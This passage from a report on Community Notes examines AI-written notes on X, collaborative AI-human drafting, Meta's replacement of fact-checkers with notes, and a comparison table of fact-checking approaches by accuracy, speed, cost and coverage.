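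According to Mündges, X publishes around 10% of proposed notes. In the four weeks that Miller and colleagues studied, the Community Writer's notes reached Helpful status on about 3,600 posts. They made up 52% of all Helpful notes, which implies a total of roughly 250 a day across X, close to the 240 a day that Meta publishes.

### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI writers that propose notes. People still rate every note, and the same algorithm decides which ones appear. A developer's program has to pass quality checks on 50 trial notes before raters see its work. The number of notes it can then propose each day depends on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

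Li and Bakker built such a writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence on each post, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed. The system skipped 29.0% of the posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% for lack of evidence, then wrote notes on most of the others. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

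The AI notes had a higher share of Helpful ratings than the human notes among left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. After adjusting for differences between individual notes and raters, their advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When the same person had rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the other cases.

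Even so, X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this partly to timing. An AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI ones. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and the penalty on notes with few ratings lowered their scores.

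To remove that handicap, Li and Bakker recomputed the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes, and 2.4% of them qualified as Helpful compared with 1.9% of the human notes. The difference in Helpful rates was too small to rule out chance. The experiment therefore supports the timing explanation but does not establish that AI notes would appear more often if they arrived on time.

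Raters called the note unnecessary in 36.6% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. This was often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Raters were about equally likely to call the two kinds incorrect, and they credited the AI notes with better sources and less biased language. On posts about AI-generated content, the AI notes had little or no advantage, and Li and Bakker point out that their program couldn't use tools such as reverse image search.

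By June 2026 the Community Writer had taken this approach much further, writing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful while using 22% of raters' ratings. For the same number of ratings, it produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes as the other writers. One reason is that a second model checks the incoming ratings every minute and can delete a note after three ratings if it looks unlikely to succeed. Speed also helped. When another writer had proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time.

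AI writers seem to have added to human work more than they replaced it. Helpful notes per day were 86.0% higher than before the first AI writer. Of the posts with a Helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had no note proposed by an AI.

Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes and built the writer, and they measure quality only by raters' approval. They trained the writing model on notes that people had found helpful, filtered its drafts by predicted helpfulness and deleted notes that raters disliked. This should increase approval whether or not the notes become more accurate. Checking a random sample of the writer's notes rated Helpful against independent research would show whether they are accurate, but Miller and colleagues report no such check.

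The risk is greater when a few AI contributors write a large share of the notes. Mündges cites reporting by Indicator that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Hundreds of people writing notes make different mistakes, but if one program writes half of them, it can make the same mistake on every post about a subject, and only the raters could catch it.

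### Drafting together

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, in which AI and people work on the same text. An experienced note writer flags a post and Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the program selects which suggestions to use in the next version. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions written for 10,600 posts up to 5 May.

Suggestions raised the notes' scores between the first draft and the final version, and the gains were largest when suggestions challenged the draft's main claim. But 48.8% of the suggestions contained nothing verifiable, and 4.8% objected to the use of AI.

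1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. If the 1.8% counts every version separately, the share of posts that got a Helpful collaborative note could be higher, but no more than about 3.3%.

The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of raters. A note needs about ten ratings to be shown, but the median collaborative note attracted five raters across all its versions, compared with 23 for human notes. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back for the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from one version to the next.

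Collaborative notes reach neglected posts. On 76.5% of the posts that had one, nobody had proposed any other kind of note. Those posts may be harder to write about, which would also lower the success rate.

### Meta's change of system

Meta's switch from paid fact-checkers to notes in the United States, announced on 7 January 2025, changed what happens to a post as well as who judges it. Under the old programme, a "false" rating reduced a post's reach, and software extended the label to copies. Notes do not reduce a post's reach, and software does not extend them to copies, but they can appear on politicians' posts, which Meta had barred its fact-checkers from rating.

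Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) states that contributors must be over 18 and have an account that is in good standing, is at least six months old, and has either a verified phone number or two-factor login. Meta admits them at random from a waiting list. *Meta expands Community Notes with user alerts* (Çıtak, 2025) reported that in September 2025 the programme had over 70,000 contributors, who had written 15,000 notes. Meta had published 6% of those, or about 900. A year later it claimed 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July 2026.

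Meta also says it now labels twice as many posts a day in the United States as it did under fact-checking. That is hard to reconcile with its European figures, which show an average of about 135,000 labels a day in 2025. At 240 notes a day, the claim can hardly be true unless Meta left out the copies that matching had labelled.

Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes shown to American users in the month before the midterm elections for Indicator, between 119 and 369 a day, and about a quarter were about politics. According to its Oversight Board, Meta had promised to publish data comparable to X's. In November it was still publishing only a page of about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours, so outsiders couldn't see rejected notes or measure how long the published ones took to appear.

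Elsewhere, including in the EU, fact-checkers still rate posts for now. In March 2026 the Oversight Board set out what Meta should consider before taking notes abroad, including safeguards in countries with repressive governments. It took no position on whether notes should expand, according to VOX-Pol. On 9 September Meta announced a test of notes in 16 Latin American countries, which is a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). During the test, people can sign up as contributors and fact-checking continues, but Meta won't show any notes to the public. Days later the Board warned that relying on notes alone could cause real-world harm, The Straits Times reported. Mündges objects that Meta hasn't said what result would persuade it to keep fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.

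### The approaches side by side

The figures in this table come from different tasks, years and platforms, so they can't be used to rank the approaches. "No figure" marks a gap in the evidence. Evidence is scarcest on cost, with prices available only for paid crowds, and nearly as scarce on accuracy on a platform.

| Approach | Accuracy | Speed | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional fact-checkers | Two agree on 63% of articles (four labels); true accuracy unknown | Median of four days after a rumour appears | Two to three working days per story at AFP; no price | 47% of 135 election rumours |
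| Paid crowd of 26 rating a headline | AUC 0.86 against fact-checkers | 36 seconds per rating; no figure for assembling the crowd | About $2.30 per article | Only the articles assigned to it |
| Trained classifier | Median F1 of 0.87 on familiar data, 0.54 on other datasets (DeBERTa) | Fraction of a second | Almost nothing per post; no exact figure | Every post, but most flags are wrong when misinformation is rare |
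| Chatbot with web search | Debunked about 75% of 15 propaganda stories; no figure on true stories | Median of 59 seconds (Grok) | No figure | Posts that users ask about |
| Fact-checking agent | No figure | About six minutes per photo | No figure | No figure |
| Claim matching | No figure for a live platform | Almost immediate once a verdict exists | No figure | Up to 49 million labelled items in the EU in 2025, including originals |
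| Community Notes, all writers | 97% of vaccine notes accurate; no agreed figure for other subjects | Average of 14 days by one estimate; no median | Volunteers' time; no figure | Of posts that AFP's US bureau checked, 20.5% on X and 3.0% on Instagram |
| AI-written notes that people rate | No figure; rated slightly more helpful than human notes | First on 60% of posts with a rival note (Community Writer) | 22% of all ratings (Community Writer); no price | 52% of Helpful notes on X in June 2026 (Community Writer) |
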